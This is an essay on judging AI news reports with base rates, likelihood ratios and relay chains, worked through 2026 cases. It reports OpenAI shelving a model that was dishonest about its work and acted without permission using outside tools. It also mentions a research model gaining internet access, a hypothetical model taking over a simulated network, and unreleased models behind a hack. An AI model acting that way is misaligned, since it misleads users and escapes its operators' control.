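Adding two imagined successes and two imagined failures is sensible if claims of that kind are true about half the time. If the base rate has been measured, the imagined results should match it. A third of merger rumors come true, so a reader could add two successes and four failures. Dennis Berman of the *Wall Street Journal*, the most prolific reporter in Ahern and Sosyura's sample, got 15 of his 24 scoops right, or 62.5%. His adjusted score would be 17/30, or about 57%, still well above the one-third average.

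The scorer should write down each claim's exact wording and deadline before the outcome is known, and should keep a separate record for each subject, as with letter grades. Claims that nobody can check should stay on the list, because a source who makes mostly uncheckable claims may have an excellent score based on only a few checkable ones.

This score estimates how often a source's claims are true. It differs from the source's hit rate, which also takes into account true claims the source never made. If models turn out to have 20 important new abilities in a year and a newsletter reported four of them in advance, its hit rate was 20%, even if every claim it published was correct. Measuring a false-alarm rate as well would require a fixed list of questions, including some where the answer turned out to be no. Hardly anyone keeps such a list for AI news, so readers usually have to guess both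 rates.

### Why remembered failures mislead

People rarely write articles about an outside laboratory reproducing a company's score, so readers hear more about the claims that fail, such as when a vice president has to delete a post. Suppose a company makes 50 claims in a year and 40 are right. If the press revisits eight of the ten failures but only four of the successes, a reader who relies on memory will think the company is wrong two times out of three, when the true figure is one in five.

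AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows how much the success rate depends on which claims are counted. The site tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A 20% success rate may be about right for extravagant predictions with short deadlines, but it is little guide to ordinary claims, such as test scores, which Chan thought were almost always correct.

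Selection can also make sources look more reliable than they are. Companies advertise the predictions they got right, and a forecaster with many followers may just be the one in a large group of guessers who got lucky. The best protection is to choose the sample before looking at the results, for example by taking every claim about capabilities in one company's announcements over a year.

### How much to discount company claims

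Sceptics have good reasons to discount what companies say. Companies gain from exaggeration, and both o3's FrontierMath score and Weil's post about Erdős problems led readers to overrate OpenAI's models. Naam's comparison suggests that even accurate benchmark results can make AI look much more useful than it is in everyday work.

People who discounted AI progress as a whole have done badly. A reader who adopted the superforecasters' views in 2025 would have been further from the truth than one who believed company leaders but allowed for some delay. Confident predictions about what AI can't do should also be judged by their track record. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that one such prediction, about how well AI would play Pokémon in 2026, had failed by June, when Anthropic's Fable finished one of the games in about 50 hours.

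These findings are compatible because a company can overstate what today's model does while the field still advances faster than most people expect. The discount should therefore usually apply to the date and the conditions. If a chief executive says in December 2026 that AI will be able to run a research project alone in six months, Todd's rule suggests a date between June 2027 and June 2028. If the same executive says that an internal model can do it already, the reader should ask what kind of project it was and how much help the model had. The claim is less surprising if public models are only a few months behind.

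## Calculating how far a report should change a forecast

To update a prior for a claim, a reader needs a likelihood ratio for the report. When the report is secondhand, the ratio depends on everyone who handled the claim, so the easiest way to calculate it is to start with the person who saw the evidence and add the others one at a time. The inputs below are invented for illustration, and a reader would replace them with her own.

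### Adding a relay

Suppose an engineer watched a model try to take over a simulated network. If it succeeded, there is a 90% chance that she says so. If it failed, there is a 5% chance that she says it succeeded, perhaps because she misread the logs. Her report of success therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.05, or 18, which would raise a reader's estimate of the probability that the model succeeded from 20% to 82%.

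Now suppose the reader hears the story from the engineer's colleague instead. There is a 70% chance that he passes on what she said. Otherwise he garbles it, and half of his garbled versions say that the model took over the network, whatever the truth. The chance that the reader hears this is

- if the model succeeded: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78
- if it failed: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.185

The ratio falls from 18 to about 4.2, and the reader ends up at 51%. Most of the drop comes from false alarms, because the colleague raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 18.5% but lowers the hit rate only from 90% to 78%.

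A more accurate engineer wouldn't help much. If she never made a mistake, the two chances would be 0.85 and 0.15, a ratio of 5.7, which is the highest any first source could reach through this colleague. Halving the colleague's garbling to 15% would raise the ratio to 7.1 even with the original engineer, so it makes sense to work on the least reliable link first.

With *h* and *f* for the first source's hit and false-alarm rates, *g* for the chance of garbling and *w* for the chance that a garbled message comes out as this claim, the ratio is

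[(1 − *g*)*h* + *gw*] / [(1 − *g*)*f* + *gw*]

and its upper limit is 1 + (1 − *g*)/(*gw*).

The ratio depends on an easily overlooked value, *w*, which is the share of garbled versions that include the claim. If 10% of them included the claim that the model took over the network, the ratio would be about 10. If 90% did, it would be about 3. An odd detail, such as the model getting in through a printer, has a low *w* because hardly anyone would produce it by accident. "AI hacked everything" has a high *w* because confused stories about AI and hacking tend to turn into that claim.

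### Longer chains

John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, pointed out early in the twentieth century that most reasoning from evidence runs through several uncertain steps. The modern name for this is cascaded inference, and the psychologist David Schum did much of the mathematics. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, found that a chain of independent steps can't be stronger than its weakest link. It is usually weaker, as more colleagues like the first one show:

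| Relays | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate, starting at 20% | Ratio if the first source never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 82% | No limit |
| 1 | 4.2 | 51% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 38% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 32% | 2.0 |

A long chain can still be reliable, though, if each relay is accurate. In 1739, the Scottish philosopher David Hume noted that by this kind of reasoning people should eventually doubt that Julius Caesar existed, and he answered that printers copy faithfully. If each relay garbles only one message in a thousand, the engineer's report still has a ratio of about 9 after a hundred relays, which is higher than after a single relay by a careless colleague.

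Even the engineer's firsthand account has to be judged in several steps. Schum (1989), in *Knowledge, probability, and credibility*, treats judging a source's credibility as a cascaded inference in itself. The blog post *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* lists his steps: whether the witness believes what she says, whether she formed that belief objectively, and whether her senses were accurate. An honest engineer can still fail at either of the last two.

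Schum and Martin also concluded that the position of a weak link doesn't matter if the steps are independent. This is exactly true when each person misses true claims as often as he invents false ones, but otherwise the order can matter. Suppose a careful person passes on 80% of the claims she hears and invents one 2% of the time, while a careless person passes on 90% and invents one 30% of the time. If the careful person saw the test and the careless one relays her report, the ratio is 2.5. If they swap places, it is 2.8, because nobody after the careful person can invent a claim.

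*Order Effects in Evidence Chains* (Phillips and Hahn, 2025) reports an experiment on this effect. Only about a quarter of people judged correctly which order gave the stronger evidence, and nearly half thought the order made no difference.

### Why do it in steps

People handle these problems much better one part at a time. Schum and Martin had 20 people judge the evidence in a criminal case, including four instances in which two similarly credible witnesses said the same thing. When people judged each witness's testimony as a whole, they gave the second witness about as much weight as the first, which counts much of the evidence twice. They also estimated the smaller probabilities behind each judgment, and when a formula combined these estimates, the second witness correctly received much less weight. When judging testimony as a whole, people also sometimes treated contradictory testimony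 as support, an error that didn't occur with the step-by-step method.

The researchers did not suggest that juries should work this way, because the number of probabilities quickly becomes enormous. They also acknowledged that not everyone accepts ordinary probability theory as the right standard for legal evidence. For a news story with three or four links, a reader needs only a few numbers.

### Surprising claims and Hume's test

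In his 1748 essay on miracles, Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false. In terms of odds, a report makes a claim more likely than not only if the report's likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against the claim. A claim with a 1% prior has odds of 99 to 1 against it. The engineer's direct report would raise its probability to 15%, and her colleague's version would raise it to 4%. If he relays the report, even a perfect witness can't raise a claim above 50% unless it started above 15%.

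Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's work after his death, objected in 1767 that people rightly believe a newspaper's report of which lottery ticket won, even though any particular ticket was very unlikely to win. The relay formula explains why. Suppose there are a million tickets and the newspaper prints a wrong number 1% of the time. Its chance of printing a particular losing number is about one in 100 million, so the report's ratio is about 100 million and the reader should be 99% sure the report is right. Exaggerated claims about an AI model differ from misprinted lottery numbers because many people would make the same exaggeration.

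Rarity also matters when a reader uses a report about one event as evidence of something else. Suppose she wants to know whether a new model is far better than its predecessor, and a far better model is four times as likely to take over the network. If the chance of a takeover is 40% for a far better model and 10% otherwise, the engineer's report of one has a ratio of 2.9. If the chances are 4% and 1%, the ratio is only 1.4, because most reports of such a rare event would be false alarms.

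### Why a grade is not a likelihood ratio

Converting an Admiralty grade into a probability and using that in Bayes' rule usually counts some of the evidence twice. Samet explains that the army's number stands for how probable the reported fact is, given everything else that is known, which makes it close to a prior.

Suppose a reader starts at 60% because released models can already do most of what a report describes, and an evaluator rates the report a 2, "probably true", for the same reason. Samet's captains put a 2 on its own at 79% on average, which is odds of about 3.8 to 1. If the reader multiplies her own odds by 3.8, she reaches 85%, but she has counted the same evidence twice. If the source's word has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, she should multiply by that instead, which gives 69%.

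The letter isn't a likelihood ratio either, because a source's record depends partly on how likely its claims were to begin with. To remove that effect, the reader can divide the odds that the source is right by the odds that claims of that kind are true in general. A B source that is right 73% of the time has a ratio of 2.7 if half of such claims are true, but if 70% are true, the ratio is only about 1.2 and the source is hardly better than average.

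### Warner's quotation under three hypotheses

"True or false" is too crude for Warner's claim about Mythos and the classified systems, because there is more than one way for it to be false. A reader can compare three explanations:

1. Mythos literally broke into most of the systems.
2. Mythos quickly found serious flaws in a test but didn't get into most of the systems.
3. Mythos had a modest result, and somebody exaggerated it.

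Suppose she starts with probabilities of 2%, 48% and 50%. She then estimates the chance that Warner would say what he said under each explanation as 80%, 30% and 5%, allowing for everyone who might have changed the story on its way to him. She multiplies each starting probability by the matching estimate, which gives 0.016, 0.144 and 0.025. She then divides each product by their sum, 0.185, to get the new probabilities.

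She treats the Associated Press account the same way, starting from the new probabilities. It quoted an official who said that Mythos had identified flaws within hours but hadn't necessarily exploited them in that time. She puts the chances of this account at 10%, 70% and 20%. These must be the chances given that Warner had already spoken, because the official may have been responding to him.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the quotation | After the quotation | Chance of the official's account | After both |
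|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal break-in | 2% | 80% | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| Flaws found quickly | 48% | 30% | 78% | 70% | 94% |
| Modest result, exaggerated | 50% | 5% | 14% | 20% | 5% |

The quotation makes a literal break-in more than four times as likely, but still only 9% likely. It raises the probability of the second explanation much more, even though Warner didn't describe it. After the official's account, the literal claim is slightly less likely than it was before either statement. The reader has still learned a lot, because she began with no idea whether the test had found much and is now fairly sure that it did.

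Writing out the steps also lets her undo one. Spellman (2011), in *Individual Reasoning*, a review of research for the US intelligence agencies, notes that people can discount repeated information if they learn beforehand that it comes from a single source, but find this hard once they have absorbed the information. If the Associated Press withdrew its story, the reader could go back to the "after the quotation" column.

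### Changing the inputs

Another reader might choose quite different numbers. Each row below changes one or two of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Literal break-in | Flaws found quickly | Modest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 94% | 5% |
| Prior for a break-in is 10% | 8% | 88% | 4% |
| Official would give the same account of a real break-in 50% of the time | 7% | 89% | 4% |
| Both of these | 29% | 67% | 3% |
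| Warner would say the same of a modest result 30% of the time | 1% | 76% | 23% |
| The same, and the official would give his account of a modest result 70% of the time | 1% | 49% | 51% |

The probability of the literal claim stays below 10% unless the reader starts out fairly open to it and also thinks the official would probably play it down. With the original chances, she would need a prior above 57% to conclude that a literal break-in was more likely than not.

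The 94% is much less reliable. In the last row, both speakers would be equally likely to say what they said whether the result was modest or serious, so their statements give the reader no reason to change her original estimate. Someone who thinks officials routinely describe minor findings as serious flaws should not be confident that this test found much.

Readers also need to make sure their probabilities add up to 100%. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British intelligence analysts a profile of a detained person and asked which of four tribes the person belonged to. The analysts knew how large each tribe was and how common 12 traits were in it. The probabilities they gave to separate tribes tended to add up to more than the probability they gave to the broader group containing those tribes. Analysts who used Analysis of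 Competing Hypotheses did slightly worse than those who used whatever method they liked. Making each analyst's numbers consistent and then averaging across analysts reduced the average error by 61%.

### Dramatic versions travel further

So far the calculation treats Warner as the only person who could have told the story. It should instead use the chance that anyone would tell it, because readers tend to hear the most dramatic version in circulation.

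Suppose ten people heard about the test, and each independently has a 5% chance of describing a modest result as a massive break-in. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the test instead found flaws quickly and each person has a 30% chance of describing that as a massive break-in, the chance that at least one does is 97%. For a literal break-in, it is practically 100%. If the press spreads whichever version is most dramatic, the quotation raises the probability of a literal break-in only from 2% to 3%, rather than to 9%, and puts flaws found quickly at 68% and a modest result at 29%.

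A more careful account doesn't necessarily stop this. When Pakistan's *Express Tribune* carried a Reuters summary of the Associated Press story, its subheading attributed Warner's words directly to the NSA's chief. Euronews' *Anthropic AI cracked classified US systems within hours, officials say* (2026) has "found flaws" instead of "cracked" in its web address, probably from an earlier headline. Both articles appeared after the official's clarification. A reader who sees a strong verb in a headline should therefore give *w* a high value.

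Secrecy can add to the effect. Spellman mentions anecdotal evidence that analysts treat more highly classified information as more valuable, even when it is no more relevant or reliable. The word "classified" in Warner's quotation shows that the subject was important, but not how well he understood the test.

### Silence, denials and missing follow-up

A refusal to comment is often uninformative, as when the NSA declined to comment on Mythos, but it can support a claim about a company that usually rebuts false stories. Suppose a company denies 60% of false rumors and 5% of true ones, and otherwise says "no comment". Its "no comment" has a ratio of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and would raise a reader's probability that a rumor is true from 20% to 37%.

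Schum and Martin found that silence can justify a bigger change of mind than direct testimony. The same goes for "I don't remember". That answer is worthless as evidence if the witness really doesn't remember. But if the engineer who ran the test says she can't recall whether the model got in, yet her emails show she discussed it the day before, she is probably hiding something.

The value of a denial depends mostly on how often the speaker would deny a true claim. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and an agency denies it. If the agency denies 90% of false claims and 60% of true ones, the reader should lower her estimate to 40%. If it would deny only 10% of true claims, because reporters would soon catch it lying, she should lower her estimate to 10%.

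Readers should also check what a denial covers. If Mythos had never got in, the official could have said so, but the remark covered only the first few hours. This is very weak evidence that something happened later, because the Associated Press was paraphrasing and the official may not have chosen the words carefully.

Missing follow-up can also count against a claim. If a model had really broken into most of the government's classified systems, some public sign would probably appear eventually, such as emergency hearings, a large request for money to replace the systems, or other senators telling the same story. Secrecy might hide this for a while. Suppose a real break-in has a 15% chance each month of producing such a sign, and no sign would appear without a break-in. One quiet month has a ratio of 0.85 and barely changes the forecast. Six quiet months have a ratio of 0.85⁶, or about 0.38,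 which would lower the probability of a literal break-in from 9% to about 3%.

Only signs that a reader would have noticed count, and many have other explanations. Defense One reported in June that parts of the NSA had lost access to the newest version of Mythos. That would be somewhat strange if the agency had just seen the model break into nearly everything and needed to find the security holes. But the White House had imposed the limits during a wider dispute with Anthropic, so the loss of access is weak evidence about the test.

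### Belief and action

A reader may have good reason to act on a report she doesn't believe. Even when a report was rated E5, meaning an improbable claim from a completely unreliable source, Samet's captains put the chance of an attack on their camp at 14% on average. A commander who agreed with them should expect no attack but still post extra guards.

An action is worth taking if the probability that the claim is true is greater than the action's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose a bank hears a rumor that an unreleased model can defeat its login system, and estimates a 3% chance that the rumor is true. If it is, the bank stands to lose $10 million. A check would cost $20,000 and prevent half of the loss, so it is worthwhile above 0.4%. Shutting the system down until the danger has passed would cost $2 million and prevent all of the loss, so it is worthwhile only above 20%.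 At 3%, the bank should check immediately and keep the system running.

This reasoning works less well when there are many reports. A bank that checked a thousand such rumors a year would spend $20 million, so it needs a way to discard the nearly worthless ones or check many at once.

Sometimes an action doesn't depend on which explanation is right. An official responsible for classified systems should ask for the logs of the Mythos test and have the flaws fixed whether the model broke in or only found a way in, and there is about a 95% chance that one of those explanations is right. A newspaper editor has to distinguish between them, because a 9% chance of a literal break-in is enough to assign a reporter to the story but far too low to print it as fact.

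Other people may assume that anyone who takes precautions against a rumor believes it. If the bank's check becomes public, a headline such as "Bank investigates AI threat to logins" will make the rumor look more credible. But the bank would have checked even at a 3% probability, so readers can learn almost nothing from the investigation until it produces a result.

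## Three reports from autumn 2026, graded step by step

The three reports are an article based on anonymous employees' accounts, a newspaper scoop that the company soon confirmed, and an accusation by three government agencies. They need different kinds of checking, but the same form works for all of them. Its nine lines are the exact claim, chain, access, motives, test conditions, independent support, grade, likelihood ratio, and what would change the result.

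The likelihood ratios are ranges because careful people will disagree about them. The ends of each range are the values a skeptical rater and a trusting rater would assign if both had read the same articles and started from the same prior.

### Employees on unreleased models

On November 24, Mills reported in Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Much of the article is about whether the companies can control these models, but the form covers only the claim about capability.

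For this rating, "far more powerful" means at least six months ahead on METR's trend, so the internal model could finish tasks about three times as long as the public model can. "Public" means available to any customer, so a model that only vetted partners can use doesn't count.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Each company had an internal model at least six months ahead of its best public one |
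| Chain | Unnamed people inside and outside the companies, then Mills |
| Access | Unknown; some sources had probably used the models |
| Motives | Mostly toward exaggeration |
| Test conditions | None given |
| Independent support | Good for "more powerful", weak for "far" |
| Grade | C2 for "more powerful", C3 for "far more powerful" |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.3 to 3 |
| What would change it | Scores for both models on the same tasks with the same budget |

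Mills cites "more than two dozen sources" for the statement that many employees no longer believe the models can be safely released, but only "sources" for the comparison between internal and public models. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the two dozen supported the comparison, or how many worked at each company. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), published five hours later, attributed the comparison to more than two dozen sources. It credited Axios, so it doesn't count as a second report.

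A reader would have to grade any one of these people F. As a group they deserve a C, because Mills knows who they are, and at least one of two dozen people close to these companies had probably used the models or seen their results. They don't deserve a B, because employees have the usual reasons to exaggerate.

The headline's claim that the models were "too powerful to ever release" also went further than the article. According to Mills, some insiders think the safety problem is fixable, and the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in nearly every field.

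Neither company disputed the comparison in the responses Mills printed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. These answers are hardly evidence either way, because a company has little reason to deny that it has something better it hasn't released.

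Mills gives three examples of what unreleased models have done. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, and unreleased models were behind the July hack of Hugging Face. All of this was already public, so it belongs in the prior rather than the likelihood ratio.

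The examples are good evidence that the internal models are very capable, but they don't measure the gap between those models and public ones. A company can give its own model far more computing time than a customer would pay for, and a public model given the same computing time might come close. OpenAI has also released newer models since the July example, so the unreleased model in the hack may now be public or out of date.

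Both raters start at 50% for each company. The trusting rater thinks that if the models were six months ahead, the sources would call them far more powerful 90% of the time, compared with 30% if they weren't. That is a ratio of 3, which takes her to 75%. The skeptical rater thinks people who work with the newest model almost always believe it is far ahead, so he puts the chances at 95% and 75%. His ratio is about 1.3, which takes him to 56%.

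Changing the definition of "far" would matter more than this disagreement. Suppose it means a full year ahead, or tasks ten times as long, and a rater starts at 10%. The sources might well use the same words about a model that was nine months ahead, so she puts the chance of seeing these reports at 95% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false, which raises her estimate to only 15%. If "far" just means clearly better on most tests, the claim is close to certain.

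If a company later releases a model that it had trained by November 24, outsiders can check the claim by comparing that model with the ones that were public that day. Outside evaluators may also learn more before then. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess the company from the inside. They will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they may not report on the capability gap, but one statement about it from METR would be stronger evidence than many anonymous ones.

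### OpenAI's canceled model

On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* published Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), about a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that was due in October. Reuters relayed the story the same day, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) appeared 34 minutes after the *Journal*'s article.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* report that OpenAI confirmed the decision that evening. After that, readers no longer had to consider the newspapers' reliability to judge whether OpenAI had canceled the release. The reason for canceling is harder to establish, so the likelihood ratio below is for the claim about the reason.

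| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | OpenAI canceled the release mainly because the model did badly in safety tests |
| Chain | Testers, then Saachi Jain, then the *Journal*, then Reuters and others |
| Access | Jain heads OpenAI's safety systems and presumably saw the results |
| Motives | Looking responsible, but at the price of admitting faults |
| Test conditions | No scores, number of trials or description of the tests |
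| Independent support | None for the test results or the reason |
| Grade | A1 for the cancellation, B2 for the poor results, B3 for the reason |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.4 to 9.5 |
| What would change it | The test results, or an account from someone else involved in the decision |

Jain's own words are fairly mild. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes a statement in which she said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work to users. Several outlets printed her comments, but she is still one source.

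Zeff gives a stronger account, based on an interview with her. He reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas and wasn't reliable enough to release safely. It showed "higher levels of deception", meaning it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

The Milwaukee Sun credits the finding about deception to the *Journal*, but Ray credits it to Jain, so "deception" is probably OpenAI's term rather than the reporter's. Ray also changed "higher levels" to "high levels". Levels that rose slightly from a low starting point might still not be high, and no outlet gave a number.

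The newspaper is the only source for other details. Zeff wrote, without naming a source, that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. This is plausible for a new model and deserves about a C2. CNA and Milwaukee Sun wrote only that OpenAI had designed the model for more complex tasks, which describes an aim rather than a result. Ray quotes OpenAI as calling "the Astra model" state of the art in several fields, but OpenAI was probably describing GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that came before the canceled model.

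Jain's admission that the model did worse than its predecessor is a statement against interest, made shortly before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Her explanation for the cancellation is less credible. OpenAI might also have canceled the model because it cost too much to run, or because a better one was nearly ready. Zeff reported that the company would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

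Zeff calls it rare for a major developer to drop a release over safety, so both raters start at 30%. Both also put the chance that OpenAI would give this explanation at 95% if it were true. The trusting rater puts the chance at 10% if it were false, because she thinks a company would hardly ever invent faults in its own product. She ends at 80% that the explanation is true. The skeptical rater says 40% rather than 10%, because safety is a more flattering reason than a disappointing model, especially in a month when OpenAI's chief executive had joined a call for slower development. He ends at 50%.

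OpenAI published more about its practices in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. It said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It also said that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases, and that a model now needs one review before staff can use it and another before release.

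The *Journal*'s story therefore appeared during a costly safety pause, which makes Jain's explanation more believable. But the account of the pause comes from the same company, so a ratio of about 1.5 seems generous enough, and it moves the raters to 86% and 60%. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which fits both explanations, since the company may have fixed the faults or had a better model almost finished.

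### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 through millions of requests, some sent through resellers that hid their origin.

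The agencies also called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Whether the companies used distillation is a separate question from whether it explains China's progress, so each gets its own column.

| Line | It happened | It is the main reason China caught up |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The six trained models on US models' outputs on a large scale, against the providers' terms | Without it, more than half of the recent narrowing of the gap would disappear |
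| Chain | Probably US companies' records and intelligence, then the agencies | The agencies, and an unnamed US official through Reuters |
| Access | Good for the requests, unclear for the training | Poor for anyone outside the Chinese companies |
| Motives | Protecting US companies and their lead | Explaining why chip controls didn't stop China |
| Test conditions | Lists of models and skills, without the underlying records | No comparison of training with and without distillation |
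| Independent support | Chinese researchers' own papers | Two people with knowledge of the industry disagree |
| Grade | B2 | C3 |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 to 17 | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| What would change it | Account records, or evidence from inside the companies | What happens if US companies block the practice |

American companies can see which accounts sent suspicious requests, but not what happened to the answers. To know that the answers were used to build a particular Chinese model, the agencies would need intelligence from inside the company that built it or traces of the answers in the model. The only footnote in the advisory's section on DeepSeek gives the source for the company's published training cost. The section cites no source for its list of the American models that DeepSeek used.

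That list can't be right as written. It names 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But it includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. Even the oldest Claude model on the list came out in February 2025, a month after R1. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, so the list may partly describe the updates, or somebody may have merged lists from different periods. The mistake is a reason to distrust the details, but only a weak reason to doubt that distillation took place.

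The lists also mix different kinds of conduct. Moonshot AI's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so training on its outputs doesn't require a hidden account.

The best support for the accusation comes from Chinese sources. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for a story that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material for training smaller Alibaba models, so the narrower claim that Alibaba has trained models on American outputs gets a 1. But an openly published paper doesn't confirm secret accounts or industrial scale. Anthropic has made similar accusations, but the agencies may have relied on its records, so the two sources may not be independent.

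In July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. The only public source for this account is a US official who spoke to Reuters. Distillation isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

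The raters start at 70% for the claim that all six companies did this on a large scale, because of the earlier accusations and the published papers. If the claim is true, both put the chance that the agencies would publicly name the six at 50%. If it is false, the trusting rater puts that chance at 3% and the skeptical rater, who worries about political pressure, at 10%. The public naming therefore raises their estimates to 97% and 92%, respectively. The agencies' further claim that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the activity needs its own estimate, and "likely" would mean only 55–80% by ODNI's definitions.

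The evidence that distillation explains China's progress is much weaker. The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the companies' work, but the number of requests doesn't show how much the answers helped. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3's main training used 14.8 trillion tokens. Even 100 billion distilled tokens would be less than 1% of that.

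A small share could still be very important, because a few thousand worked solutions late in training can teach a model things it doesn't learn from a mass of ordinary text. Reuters describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for further training one of Alibaba's large models. To measure the effect properly, a developer would have to train the same model with and without such examples.

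A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. This official and the three agencies speak for one government, so they count roughly as one source. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed. They said that distillation had helped but that the developers had also improved their algorithms, training data, engineering and the design of their models.

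Each side has something to gain from its explanation. US officials restricted China's access to advanced chips to slow its progress, and copying is a more comfortable explanation for them than Chinese engineering. Chinese developers want credit for their own work. The two views may be compatible, because distillation could be the largest of five factors and still account for less than half of the progress.

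For the stricter claim in the table, both raters start at 30%. The trusting rater thinks the agencies may have sources inside the companies, so she gives their assessment a ratio of 3. She gives the two people's disagreement a ratio of 0.8, since they would probably have said the same thing anyway. The product, 2.4, raises her estimate to 51%. The skeptical rater uses 1.2 and 0.5, and the product, 0.6, lowers his to 20%.

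Later events could provide a better test. The agencies urged US companies to detect distillation and to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. If the companies manage this and Chinese models still keep pace for another year, distillation probably wasn't the main reason for their progress. If Chinese models fall behind, the cause will be harder to identify, because the US government also announced tighter limits on chips in November.

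### What happens when the priors differ too

So far the raters have shared a prior, so all their disagreement has come from how they read the evidence. Real raters would usually have different priors. The last two columns show the results if the trusting rater starts 15 percentage points higher and the skeptical rater 15 points lower.

| Claim | Shared prior | Trusting | Skeptical | Trusting, higher prior | Skeptical, lower prior |
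|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's internal model is six months ahead | 50% | 75% | 56% | 85% | 41% |
| OpenAI canceled its model mainly over safety tests | 30% | 86% | 60% | 92% | 39% |
| Six Chinese companies distilled on a large scale | 70% | 97% | 92% | 99% | 86% |
| Distillation is the main reason China caught up | 30% | 51% | 20% | 66% | 10% |

The raters agree fairly closely that large-scale distillation happened, even though their priors were 30 points apart. The trusting rater's ratio for that claim is more than three times the skeptical rater's, but this makes little difference because both raters' priors and ratios were high.

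The raters disagree most about why OpenAI canceled its model and why China caught up. When they start from different priors, their ratings differ by 53 and 56 points, respectively. More articles quoting Jain or the same officials wouldn't close these gaps. The raters would do better to compare the assumptions behind their numbers, such as how often a company blames safety for a commercial decision, and look for past cases that could show which assumptions are right.
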